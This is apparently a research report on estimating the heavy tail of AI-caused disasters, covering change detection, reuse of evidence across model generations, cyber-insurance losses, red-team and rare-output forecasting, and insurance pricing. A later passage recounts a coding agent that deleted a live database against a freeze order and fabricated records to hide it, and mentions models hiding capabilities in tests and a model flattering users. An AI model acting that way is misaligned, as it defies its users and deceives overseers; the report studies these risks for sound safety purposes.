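Once a regime is over, an analyst can test the whole record once instead of deciding after every event whether to sound an alarm. That single test can use the entire allowance for false alarms. If the analyst knows the old exponent and when the regime began and ended, the best test for a heavier tail is to add up the logarithms of the event sizes and check whether the total is improbably high for the old exponent.

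With five events and the usual 5% significance level, the test detects a fall from 1.5 to 1.0 if the geometric mean of the death tolls (the fifth root of their product) exceeds about 340. After such a fall, this happens about 27% of the time. The five events in the earlier CUSUM example have a geometric mean of 279, which gives a p-value of 0.12, so the test would not detect a change even though one event killed 2,000 people.

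More events help, but slowly:

| Events in the regime | Chance of detecting α from 1.5 to 1.0 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 27% |
| 6 | 30% |
| 8 | 35% |
| 36 | 80% |

For a fall to 0.75, five events give a 52% chance, and about 12 events give 80%.

Looking back after a regime ends removes the deadline for detecting the change, but the only events it adds are those that come to light late. If reports lagged as they do for self-driving cars, a fifth of the events in an 18-month regime would surface after it ended. A record of five events might then grow to six, which would raise the chance of detection by only three percentage points.

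Waiting can help more with learning how large the events were. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026), which uses insurance claims, leaves 2025 out of its comparisons between years because 60% of that year's claims were still open. A breach's costs can keep rising for years as lawsuits and regulatory cases proceed. If the largest losses take longest to settle, early data would make the tail seem lighter than it is.

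#### When the dates are unknown

The 27% depends on dates that come from outside the harm record, such as a model's release and retirement. An analyst who instead searches the record for the most dangerous-looking stretch will often find a striking one by chance alone. Hjort's search for the sharpest break in the war data had the same problem.

*Practical properties of the CUSUM process* gives a simple correction. *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) shows that, in a search through n observations for a temporary change with unknown dates, setting the limit at

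ln((n + 1) / 0.05)

keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. For a record of 50 events the limit is 6.9. A fall from 1.5 to 1.0 would need about 73 events to produce that much evidence on average, which is more than the record contains. Only when the record holds about 78 events, all of them from the new regime, does the average evidence reach the limit. This limit works for any pair of distributions, so it is stricter than necessary for most of them. An analyst who calculates it for the two power laws in question can use a lower one.

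*Detection and Estimation of Multiple Transient Changes* (2021) applies the same approach to finished records, including those with several temporary changes. Its test for a single change checks whether CUSUM's highest value in the record exceeds a limit. A live monitor using the same limit would have sounded an alarm the first time CUSUM passed it. Knowing the dates gives hindsight an advantage, but this test finds nothing that the monitor would have missed, unless late reports have changed the record.

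Changes in the event rate are similarly harder to detect when their timing is unknown. *Minimax and adaptive tests for detecting abrupt and possibly transitory changes* (2021) calculates how large a change must be for any test to detect it reliably. If the analyst knows only the start or only the length of the change, the smallest detectable change grows by a factor of at most about √(ln ln L), where L measures the amount of data. If the analyst knows neither, the factor is about √(ln L). For L = 100, these factors are 1.2 and 2.1, ignoring constants that the theory does not determine.

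Testing every generation in turn also makes a false alarm more likely. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm passes 50% after 14 generations, even if the tail never changes. A stricter threshold for each test can keep that chance low, but it makes real changes harder to detect.

### A regime without events

Some regimes will leave no large-harm events at all. Their records contain no information about the tail exponent, because there are no sizes to measure. They do limit the event rate, as the years since ChatGPT's release do, but only loosely. The 95% upper limit is about three divided by the length of the period in years:

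| Period without events | Upper limit on events a year |
|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 22 |
| 131 days | 8 |
| 18 months | 2 |
| Three years | 1 |

Going 131 days without a large-harm event is therefore compatible with a rate of about eight such events a year. It may not show that the rate has fallen, either. If the previous regime averaged five events a year and the rate stayed the same, there would be a 17% chance of seeing none in 131 days.

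The remaining danger depends mostly on the exponent. At eight events a year, an exponent of 1.5 gives about a 0.03% annual chance of an event with more than 100,000 deaths, while an exponent of 1.0 gives about 0.8%. A regime without events provides no evidence about which exponent is correct.

Late reporting weakens the limit further. Incidents in the Cyentia Institute's data appear to fall in the last quarter of 2024, which the institute attributes to incidents that had not yet come to light. If analysts have linked only half of AI-caused large-harm events to AI by the end of a 131-day regime, a record with no such events is consistent with a rate as high as about 17 a year.

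## How much does the harm record of one generation say about the next?

Suppose the tail exponent typically changes by about a third between generations of AI, and each generation causes five large-harm events. All earlier generations together then provide as much evidence about the current generation as roughly 5.4 more of its own events would. This about doubles the evidence, but the total is still far short of the 49 events needed for a reliable alarm. Earlier generations would provide more evidence if successive generations were more alike, but nobody has measured how alike they are.

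### Full reuse and full discard

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) argues against both pooling old and new records as if nothing had changed and discarding the old record to start again. Pooling can lead to overconfidence, and discarding wastes evidence that was expensive to collect. The paper finds that safety engineers often do one or the other.

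With AI, it is easy to argue for discarding the old events, because they came from systems that are no longer in use and the new systems can do things the old ones could not. An estimate from the new events alone is very imprecise, but the behavior of earlier models cannot distort it.

Reusing the harm records of earlier generations could make the estimate of the exponent more precise. Five events give a standard error of 45%, while fifty events from ten generations would reduce it to 14%. Successive generations also have a lot in common, because the same few companies train them in similar ways, and the hospitals, banks and police forces that limit the damage change much more slowly than the models do. If those institutions largely determine how far a disaster can grow, the exponent might stay about the same when the models change.

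### Wars and changing weapons

Wars are the best-known example of a tail that seems to have stayed stable through enormous changes in technology. Armies went from muskets to nuclear missiles between 1823 and 2003, yet Clauset found that one power law, with an exponent of 0.53 (standard error 0.07), fits the 51 largest wars of the period. Clauset calls this stability a "profound mystery", given how much population, trade, communication and the number of states also changed.

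If the exponent is stable, fully reusing the records of earlier generations is very useful. Clauset's model gives a 43% chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War in any hundred years, which nobody could estimate from the wars of a single generation.

But the evidence for stability is weaker than the good fit suggests. The test of fit ignores the order of the wars, so it would give the same result if all the largest ones had come first. Comparing early wars with late ones does test stability, but 51 wars are too few for a precise comparison. If we split them into halves, each half gives an exponent with a standard error of about 20%. One exponent would have to be about 1.7 times the other for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. The doubling that Hjort found after 1965 is only a little larger than that.

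The finding of stability also depends on how one measures a war. Clauset counts total deaths because there is little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population. That is a reasonable choice, but Clauset points out that dividing deaths by world population nearly always produces an apparent decline, because the population has grown so much.

Even a constant exponent could be a coincidence. Clauset suggests that wars among European powers may have become rarer while conflicts in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia became more common, so the two trends cancelled out. If so, we have no reason to expect them to keep cancelling out.

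The stability found in wars between states may not carry over to harms from AI. It does not carry over even to civil wars, which people fought in the same centuries with many of the same weapons. Clauset left civil wars out because they have different causes and fewer of them become very large. Harms from AI differ from wars between states much more than civil wars do.

Nuclear weapons are another reason for doubt. They greatly increased the number of people a war could kill, but no two countries have fought a nuclear war against each other, so we can learn almost nothing from the wars since 1945 about how deadly one would be. Similarly, a new AI ability that nobody has yet misused could make the tail heavier without changing the harm record.

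The war data show that a technological revolution can happen without visibly changing the exponent, but they are poor grounds for assuming that the next revolution won't visibly change it.

### A drifting exponent

A middle course is to assume that the exponent changes somewhat with each generation, so that old events still count, but for less. The calculation is simplest with ln α, the logarithm of the exponent, because its standard error is about 1/√n for n events, whatever the value of α.

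Suppose each generation causes five large-harm events, and ln α takes a random step between generations, equally likely to go up or down, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A typical step then multiplies or divides α by 1.35. α would fall by a third or more, as it does from 1.5 to 1.0, in about 9% of generations.

After the first generation, the variance of the estimate is 1/5, or 0.20. Moving to the second generation adds 0.3², or 0.09, which raises it to 0.29. An estimate from n current events has a variance of 1/n, so the old record is now equivalent to 1/0.29, or 3.4, current events. The second generation adds five events of its own, which brings the total to 8.4 and lowers the variance to 1/8.4, or 0.12. Moving to the third generation adds 0.09 again.

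| Generation | Worth of the past, in current events | Total with five new events | Standard deviation of ln α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.0 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 8.4 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 9.8 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 10.2 | 0.31 |
| Limit | 5.4 | 10.4 | 0.31 |

The process settles when each generation adds as much information as the next step destroys. If V is the variance at that point, then

1/V = 1/(V + 0.09) + 5

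This rearranges to 5V² + 0.45V − 0.09 = 0, which gives V = 0.0965 and a standard deviation of 0.31. The record of earlier generations is therefore worth as much as 1/(0.0965 + 0.09), or 5.4, events from the next generation, however many generations it covers. Even if the analyst knew the previous generation's exponent exactly, this would be worth only 1/0.09, or 11, events.

Even with a standard deviation of 0.31, a best estimate of 1.5 for α has a 95% range of about 0.8 to 2.8, compared with 0.6 to 3.6 for the five current events alone. Both ranges include 1.0, so neither rules out a fall to that value.

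### Learning that never finishes

In the long run, this estimate gives 48% of its weight to the current generation's events, 25% to the previous generation's, and 13% to those of the generation before that. Economists call this method constant-gain learning. Nagel and Xu (2019) use it in *Asset Pricing with Fading Memory* to model how investors learn about economic growth, and explain that it is the best way to track a quantity that drifts at random. Following earlier research on survey data, they give the latest quarter a weight of 1.8%, so a quarter's influence halves about every nine and a half years.

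More data eventually give a precise estimate of a fixed quantity. Constant-gain learning gives old data less weight as new data arrive, so some uncertainty always remains. Likewise, if the exponent drifts between generations of AI, our uncertainty about it will stop shrinking, even after a century of good records.

Discounting older data is a mistake if the exponent does not drift. In Nagel and Xu's model, the true average growth rate is constant, and investors make predictable errors because they forget old data. If the exponent were constant, the standard error under the weights above would stay at about 0.25 no matter how many generations were observed, while pooling ten generations would reduce it to 0.14.

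Pooling all the generations when the exponent drifts is the worse mistake. If it drifts by 0.3 per generation, an analyst who pools ten generations with equal weight will report a standard error of 0.14, but the typical error for the current generation will be 0.53, which is larger than the 0.45 from using only the five current events. In this example, pooling every generation becomes worse than using only the current one once there are eight generations to pool. Pooling only the latest three gives a typical error of 0.34, nearly as good as the best possible weighting.

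### How large is the drift?

Everything so far depends on the drift of 0.3, which is an assumption.

| Typical step in ln α | Chance of a fall by a third or more in one generation | Worth of the past, in current events | Standard deviation of ln α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003% | 20 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 5.4 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 21% | 2.6 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 | 34% | 0.9 | 0.41 |

With a drift of 0.1, the past record is as informative as 20 events, but only because the analyst has assumed that the kind of change people worry about is very unlikely. Someone who fears a fall from 1.5 to 1.0 cannot consistently use that value. The analyst will not soon be able to determine the drift from the harm record, because the error in a five-event estimate (0.45) is larger than the changes being measured.

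The past record matters relatively more when current events are rare. The upper limit of 0.75 large-harm events a year implies roughly one per 18-month generation. At that rate, a drift of 0.3 makes the past record worth about 2.9 events, so nearly three quarters of the information would come from models that are no longer current. The standard deviation would be about 0.5, though the formula is only rough with so few events.

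Assuming random drift also means assuming that improvement and deterioration are equally likely. If α instead fell by 18% in every generation, an analyst who assumed random drift would overestimate it by about 24% in the long run, for example estimating 1.24 when the true exponent was 1.0, and would consistently underestimate the danger.

Real changes are probably less regular than this. Most new models differ little from their predecessors, but a few, such as the first reasoning models, may differ a lot. The average discount is too large after a minor release, when nearly the whole record can be reused, and too small after a major one, when the record may be almost useless. The analyst therefore needs to know which kind of release it was, and can rarely tell from five events.

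### When the new system is supposed to be no worse

Engineers who replace a system usually expect the new one to be better, and they would like to use that expectation as evidence of its safety. Several regulators already accept arguments that compare a new system with an existing one. French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" to the old one, and the US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval process for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

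Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) formalize this idea in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. They express their no-worse-than assumption as the assessor's probability, say 90%, that the new system fails no more often than the old one.

They combine it with conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before any testing. Few people can justify a complete prior. In the conservative version, the assessor makes only a few statements that are easier to defend, then reports the worst result that any prior fitting those statements would give.

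Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and 90% sure that the replacement is no worse. Before any tests, the replacement's worst-case expected failure rate is 11%, because it could fail every time in the 11% of cases where at least one of these beliefs is wrong. Ten tests without a failure reduce the rate to 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to just over 0.1%.

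But the worst case never falls below 0.1%, however many tests the new system passes, because the old system may fail exactly once in 1,000 and the new one may be exactly as bad. A lower figure requires a further assumption about the old system. If there is also a 50% chance that the old system has no faults, 10,000 tests of the new system without a failure bring the worst case down to about 0.004%.

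Littlewood and colleagues show that using everything known about the old system as the prior for the new one is too optimistic, even if the new system is certain to be no worse. This prior gives some probability to very high failure rates, which testing quickly rules out. In the worst case, that probability is on moderately high rates instead, which many tests may not rule out. In one of their examples, after 10,000 tests without a failure, the expected failure rate is about 1 in 12,000 under this prior and about 1 in 7,200 in the worst case.

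### How much can a safe record replace?

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply the same method to a self-driving car that moves from winter driving to summer driving in one city. Difficult conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, so they assume 90% confidence that the car does no worse in summer. For each season, they also assume 80% confidence that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios. They then ask how confident an assessor can be that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios.

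With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter record, confidence is 84%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 90%, the same gain as about 120 more summer scenarios, so each winter scenario is worth roughly an eighth of a summer one. Confidence levels off at about 90% as the winter record grows.

A similar levelling off occurs with a drifting exponent. In both calculations, the usefulness of past records has a limit that depends on how closely the two periods resemble each other.

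However, only the weather changed in this example, while the car and its software stayed the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system for future work. A new generation of AI changes the system, and often what people use it for.

Littlewood and colleagues give an example of the assumption failing. Engineers reused the navigation unit of the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5, believing the new rocket would be no harder on it. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, which produced a number too large for the old software to handle, and the first Ariane 5 broke apart less than a minute after launch in 1996. The unit's good record came from conditions that the more powerful rocket soon exceeded.

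### Self-driving cars after a software update

Companies that make self-driving cars update their software while the cars are on the road, so they constantly have to judge how far miles driven on an old version count as evidence about the new one. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A widely cited RAND Corporation study calculated that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence, without using any prior knowledge, that it is at least as safe.

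*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how much prior knowledge can change that figure. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs 69 million miles of driving, while one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

Now suppose a car has driven those 69 million miles and its maker installs a new version of the software. The miles that the new version needs depend on how confident the assessor is that it is no worse (the 90% row is a calculation from their formula):

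| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 90% | about 117 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

One percentage point of doubt that the new version is at least as safe as the old one adds 19 million miles to the driving needed to assess it. If the assessor is 80% confident of this, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one did. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor had a strong prior belief that the old version was safe, but has only the weaker belief that the new one is no worse.

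Beyond a certain point, a longer safe record for the old version makes it harder to show that the new version is safe. If the old version drives billions of miles without a death, it must be extremely safe. The worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs is then that the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is not, and more miles driven by the old version cannot rule that out.

A fleet that drives 100 million miles a year would need ten weeks to cover the 19 million miles required at 99% confidence, and 20 months to cover the 170 million required at 80%. If its maker changed the software substantially every six months, the fleet could cover the shorter distance before the next change but not the longer one. The California test fleets together took four years to drive 23.4 million miles.

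The harm record doesn't need to start over with every update. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a car's overall failure rate may stay about the same when its main software changes, if a simple safety system can stop the car whenever that software goes wrong. This could apply to AI if a new model runs behind the same access limits and human approvals as the old one. But a new model may fail in ways the old safeguards never had to deal with, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge for cars.

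### Fewer failures, larger disasters

The no-worse-than assumption is about how often a system fails. For cars, the failure rate captures most of the danger, because a single crash can kill only a limited number of people. An AI system could fail less often than its predecessor and still be far more dangerous, because each failure could do much more harm.

Suppose the old generation causes five large-harm events a year, with an exponent of 1.5 and a threshold of 100 deaths. The new one makes fewer mistakes and causes 2.5 a year, but people let it work alone for longer and give it access to more systems, so its exponent is 1.0. Expected deaths triple, from about 1,500 to about 4,500 a year, if we cut the tail off at the world's population. The annual chance of an event with more than 100,000 deaths rises from 0.016% to 0.25%, a factor of 16. An assessor who is certain, correctly, that the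 new generation fails no more often could still miss both increases.

In this example, events with more than 400 deaths become more common and smaller ones become rarer. The new generation would have to cause 32 times fewer large-harm events than the old one to keep the chance of an event above 100,000 deaths from rising.

A better version of the assumption would be that, for any number of deaths, events that kill more people than that are no more common than before. A new generation should meet this standard, but the harm record cannot support much confidence that it does, because the record contains few or no events of the sizes that matter most. That confidence would have to come from other evidence, such as evaluations of what the new system can do.

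Records that lack detail cause a related problem. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study software that decides whether a self-driving car needs to intervene, for instance by braking. The software can fail by intervening for no reason or by not intervening when it should, but some logs record only that it failed, without saying which failure occurred. They find that assessors who use such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious. Similarly, most AI incident databases do not record how many deaths or how much financial loss each incident caused.

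### Do old cyber losses predict new ones?

Cyber losses are a closer comparison than car crashes, because the technology changes quickly and the losses range from trivial to enormous. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, examined insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They used a language model to find claims with a common cause, and identified more than 150 events with losses below $1 billion and four with larger losses, including the CrowdStrike outage. They measured each event mainly by its number of victims, because the claims do not show the full economic losses.

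The sizes are consistent with a power law with an exponent of 0.74, so an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare. The Cyentia Institute's figures for 2015 to 2019 implied an exponent of about 0.76. The two records cover different years and measure size differently, so their close agreement gives some support for reusing old data.

The agreement is only approximate evidence, though. With so few events, the exponent could have changed by about a quarter between the two periods without a clear sign of it. Victim counts are also an imperfect substitute for financial losses. Henderson and colleagues cite research showing that the loss per record falls as data breaches get larger. If large events also cost less per victim, the tail of losses is lighter than the tail of victim counts.

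The frequency of very large losses has been much less stable. The fit to the 2020–2024 claims implies that an event ten times as large as the 2023 MOVEit breach happens once every 28 years. If MOVEit is counted as a $1 billion loss, such an event is a $10 billion loss, and nine occurred in the 28 years from 1998 to 2026. If the true rate were one per 28 years, the chance of nine or more would be about one in a million. The estimated rate is very uncertain, but the true rate would have to be several times higher for nine events to be unsurprising.

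Henderson and colleagues still consider the forecast plausible, because 82% of recorded losses from cyber catastrophes occurred between 1998 and 2004. Annual losses in those seven years averaged about 14 times those in the years since. The loss distribution has such a heavy tail that a few events can dominate the total, so the concentration of losses alone doesn't prove that the risk fell. But if they measure against the CrowdStrike loss of $1.7 billion instead, only one event since 2005 was ten times as large, which fits a rate of one every 28 years.

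An insurer who relied on the 1998–2004 record would therefore have greatly overestimated the losses of the next two decades. It is unclear whether the exponent also changed, because Henderson and colleagues did not fit one to the early years. For now, it is sensible to discount old data heavily when estimating how often large losses occur, and less heavily when estimating how their sizes are distributed.

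The exponent may last because it depends on how people react to attacks. When the NotPetya malware spread in 2017, companies that heard about it shut down their computers before it reached them. Henderson and colleagues suggest that such reactions limit the worst losses. People will keep reacting this way whatever software attackers use, but only if they have time. An AI system that spread an attack within minutes could remove that limit, and the old exponent would then no longer apply.

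The claims end in 2024, before any model was as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview. Henderson and colleagues estimate from those claims that a loss of about $200 billion will occur once every 206 years on average. If AI lowered the exponent from 0.74 to 0.6 without changing the number of events, such a loss would become about five times as frequent. Detecting that change would take about 195 events by Lorden's formula. The claims contain roughly 30 events a year, so detection would take more than six years, and several generations of AI could be released and replaced in that time.

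## What evidence does not have to wait for large harms?

Developers can test a model before they release it, and investigators can learn from an incident that hurt nobody. This evidence arrives within days or months, while a change in the tail may take decades to show up in the record of harms. It can show that a new generation could cause worse disasters, or that a disaster would reach more people, but nobody can yet use it to estimate a tail exponent, because the exponent also depends on how far harm spreads once something has gone wrong, which nobody has measured for AI.

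### Testing what a model can do

A capability evaluation gives a model tasks that could help cause a disaster, such as finding flaws in software. A safety evaluation measures how often the model does something it shouldn't, either in simulated everyday use or while testers try to provoke it (red teaming). Both can be finished before the model has any users.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on imagined AI disasters, describes one such test. In an exercise published in 2024, the RAND Corporation had teams of researchers play terrorists and plan a biological attack. Access to a language model made little appreciable difference to their plans. The result was reassuring about the models of the time but is no evidence about the models of 2026, so someone has to repeat the exercise for each generation.

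Evaluations can also reveal a new danger before anyone exploits it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that Mozilla, with help from Claude Mythos Preview, shipped 423 security fixes for Firefox in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025. An attacker with the same model could presumably have found many of the same flaws. The fixes were therefore strong evidence that large cyberattacks had become easier, though not of how often they would happen or how much damage they would do.

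A test result that suggests a model is safe is harder to interpret than one that suggests it is dangerous. A model may fail a task because the testers used the wrong prompts, or it may hide what it can do. Safeguards that hold on the first prompt often weaken by the tenth, so a short test can make a model look safer than it is. Tests also become too easy, as METR's time-horizon tasks have for the newest models.

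### Forecasting rare behaviour

A model that answers billions of requests will sometimes do things that never appeared in a test of a thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) present a method for predicting such failures from a small test. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and they tested the method on Anthropic's models.

A model's answers vary. If someone asks it the same dangerous question many times, it may comply once in 10,000 attempts and refuse the rest. Jones and colleagues call the chance that it complies the question's elicitation probability. This gives a developer much more information than a single refusal does, because a question with a 1 in 10,000 chance is more worrying than one with a 1 in a billion chance.

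The next step uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and assume that the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of the three standard patterns for extremes. The logarithm of the share of questions above a given score then falls along a straight line. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. In terms of the probabilities themselves, this gives

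−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one question in n exceeds, and C and k come from the fitted line.

Suppose a small test finds that one question in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. The left side of the formula falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. It should fall by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of questions:

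| Number of questions (n) | Elicitation probability that about one question exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

The chance of at least one harmful answer is about 0.1% if users ask 1,000 such questions once each, and about 74% if they ask a million.

To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small samples to predict the highest elicitation probability among up to 90,000 questions. Forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes and four models, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

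These are good results for such a small test, but the conditions were favourable. The test questions and the later questions came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails. The longest forecasts covered three orders of magnitude, and a forecast from 1,000 questions to a billion would have to cover six. Most of the experiments also measured the chance of one fixed harmful sentence, because sampling thousands of full answers to every question would have taken too much computation.

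Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily, collect answers from the altered version, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the altered one. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model, it counts as a thousandth of an answer. The method matched brute-force estimates while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's parameters, and they tried it only on fairly small models that answer a single question without reasoning first.

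Their results show why one answer per question is a poor basis for comparing models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 dangerous questions when tested only on their most likely answer to each. After 10,000 samples per question, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions and Qwen to 64%. If these were two generations of one company's model, an ordinary test with one answer per question would have rated them equally safe.

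Wording matters even more. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 gave a harmful answer about once in a million attempts. When Angell and colleagues asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread", it did so 19% of the time. They could still predict the worst case among thousands of reworded questions using a sample of 30% of them, but again the sample came from the same source as the rest.

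Both methods produce estimates for one model, and a developer has to run them again for the next. The developer can reuse the questions and the software that grades the answers, so the second run should be quicker.

Both papers use the mathematics of extremes, but their forecasts concern how likely a harmful answer is, not how much harm follows. Instructions for making a poison might lead to no deaths or to thousands. The forecasts therefore help estimate the event rate but provide almost no information about the tail exponent.

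### Causes of smaller incidents

An incident too small to count in a statistical test of large harms can still show how a large one might happen. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes a case in which a user told a coding agent from the company Replit to freeze all changes. The agent deleted a live database and then invented about 4,000 records to cover it up. The incident shows that the agent could destroy live data and that nothing stopped it. The same would be true of a more capable agent with the same access to a hospital's records.

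Investigators reconstruct an incident from logs of what the agent received, did and produced. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that they look for causes in the system's design and training, in the conditions around it, and in the agent's own mistakes of observation, reasoning and action. If they report only that "the chatbot hallucinated", readers cannot tell whether the cause was bad training data, a malicious prompt or badly written instructions, and each needs a different remedy.

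The cause also determines whether the finding remains useful for the next generation. If the agent deleted the database because of a quirk in its training, a new model may not share the quirk. If it happened because the company let an agent delete live data without a person's approval, the danger remains until the company changes its rules.

Medicine offers a precedent. American anaesthetists and their insurers pooled confidential malpractice claims, studied what had gone wrong and wrote safety rules based on the findings. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the share of claims that involved death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. Many people credit the project with much of this improvement, though other medical advances probably helped. Anaesthetists also had an advantage over AI investigators, because their patients' bodies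 worked the same way throughout, while AI systems keep changing.

Such findings can be available within weeks, though some are never made. A web page that contained a malicious instruction may have changed before anyone looks at it, and a company's lawyers may prefer not to put its mistakes in writing.

### Weak points outside the model

The damage a disaster can do also depends on whom it can reach, and analysts can study that before one happens. Three companies supply roughly 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on, and the supply of models is even more concentrated, so a flaw at one provider could affect a large share of agents at once.

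In 2025, a change to GPT-4o spread quickly this way. OpenAI made the model more agreeable for everyone who used it, and many users found that it now flattered them and reinforced their delusions. OpenAI reversed the change a week later, which shows that concentration also lets one company fix a problem everywhere. Many application developers keep a backup provider, which limits the damage from an outage but not from a flaw that nobody has noticed.

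Concentration of this kind can make the tail heavier, because it turns many separate failures into one large one. The concentration can also outlast any particular model. But according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, nobody systematically tracks how many agents rely on the same models, tools and data sources.

Unpatched software is a less stable weakness. Some of the flaws that Mythos-class models found had survived decades of expert review. They became much more dangerous once a machine could find them easily, and less dangerous again wherever people installed the fixes. An inventory of old software in hospitals or power stations can stay accurate for years, but the danger that software poses depends on what the newest models can do.

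### The insurers' case

Insurers usually price a risk from past claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that this will not work for AI agents, because loss data lose their value in months and claims can take a year or more to influence prices. It proposes using test results as a partial substitute. The core of its pricing formula is

expected loss = severity × probability × exposure

Tests in simulated everyday use give the probability that the agent fails, red teaming helps estimate how bad a failure could be, and records of actual use give the exposure. Insurers would repeat the tests regularly, for example every quarter.

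Suppose an agent that pays invoices makes an improper payment in 2 of 100,000 simulated transactions. A customer with a million transactions a year should expect about 20 improper payments. At an average cost of $500 each, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. The insurer can calculate this before the customer has lost anything, and can recalculate it when the model changes.

This approach seems reasonable for frequent, modest losses but weaker for rare, very large ones. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes red teaming as a way to bound the worst losses, but it gives only a lower bound. If testers get the agent to send $50,000 to a stranger, the maximum loss is at least $50,000 and could be far higher.

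Many of the people behind the proposal would profit from it. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and others work for insurers and brokers, including QBE, Generali and Aon. The author list also includes academics and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, and not everyone on it endorses every claim. The commercial interest is a reason to ask whether test scores predict losses, though it does not make the argument wrong.

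The report offers no such evidence for AI. It says insurers still have to learn which evaluations are most predictive, and will probably do so by auditing customers and comparing the results with later claims. That comparison could work for common losses, but like every other test, it would have too few catastrophes to draw on.

The report's evidence from other kinds of insurance is mixed. Over eight years, the quarter of cyber insurers with the lowest loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) had ratios on average 29% lower than the market's. The report attributes this partly to better security checks, but because the group was chosen by loss ratio, some insurers would have been in it by luck alone. In a German survey, cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured businesses and by 250% across the economy, but the insured businesses may have been more careful to begin with.

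By the 1970s, when there had been very few nuclear accidents, insurers estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 reactor-years. A later study found that this was the right order of magnitude. A government report from the same period had estimated one in 20,000, which was far too optimistic. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* credits the insurers' accuracy partly to their engineers and site inspections. Experts can therefore sometimes estimate the frequency of rare accidents well, but this example does not show that they can estimate how severe those accidents will be.

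### Imagined disasters

Some disasters have no precedent and will not show up in any test, because nobody has thought to look for them. *Dark Speculation* proposes imagining them systematically. It bases this on an exercise that the US government already requires of insurers, who must estimate their losses in a detailed scenario. One scenario describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

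Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write such stories about AI and a separate group of underwriters estimate how often each disaster would happen and how much it would cost. The organisers would then combine the estimates with those for real events, publish the result and start again with a new story. In one of their examples, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway, where the affected cars carry 5,000 passengers.

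The estimates go into a compound Poisson model, a standard tool in insurance. Events arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, and each causes a loss of random size, with an average of ξ. The expected loss per year is

λ × ξ

A disaster that happens once a century and kills 20,000 people on average adds 200 expected deaths a year. If an analyst who does not use scenarios has a probability π of thinking of it anyway, their estimate will be too low by an average of (1 − π) × λ × ξ, where λ × ξ is the disaster's expected deaths a year. With π at 30%, that is 140 deaths a year.

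λ and ξ are guesses, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that, without a real catastrophe, "there is no reality check". But they argue that the guesses can be treated as measurements with random errors. If the errors average zero, the expected loss stays correct and only the uncertainty around it grows. Leaving the disaster out means assuming that it cannot happen, which is certain to make the estimate too low.

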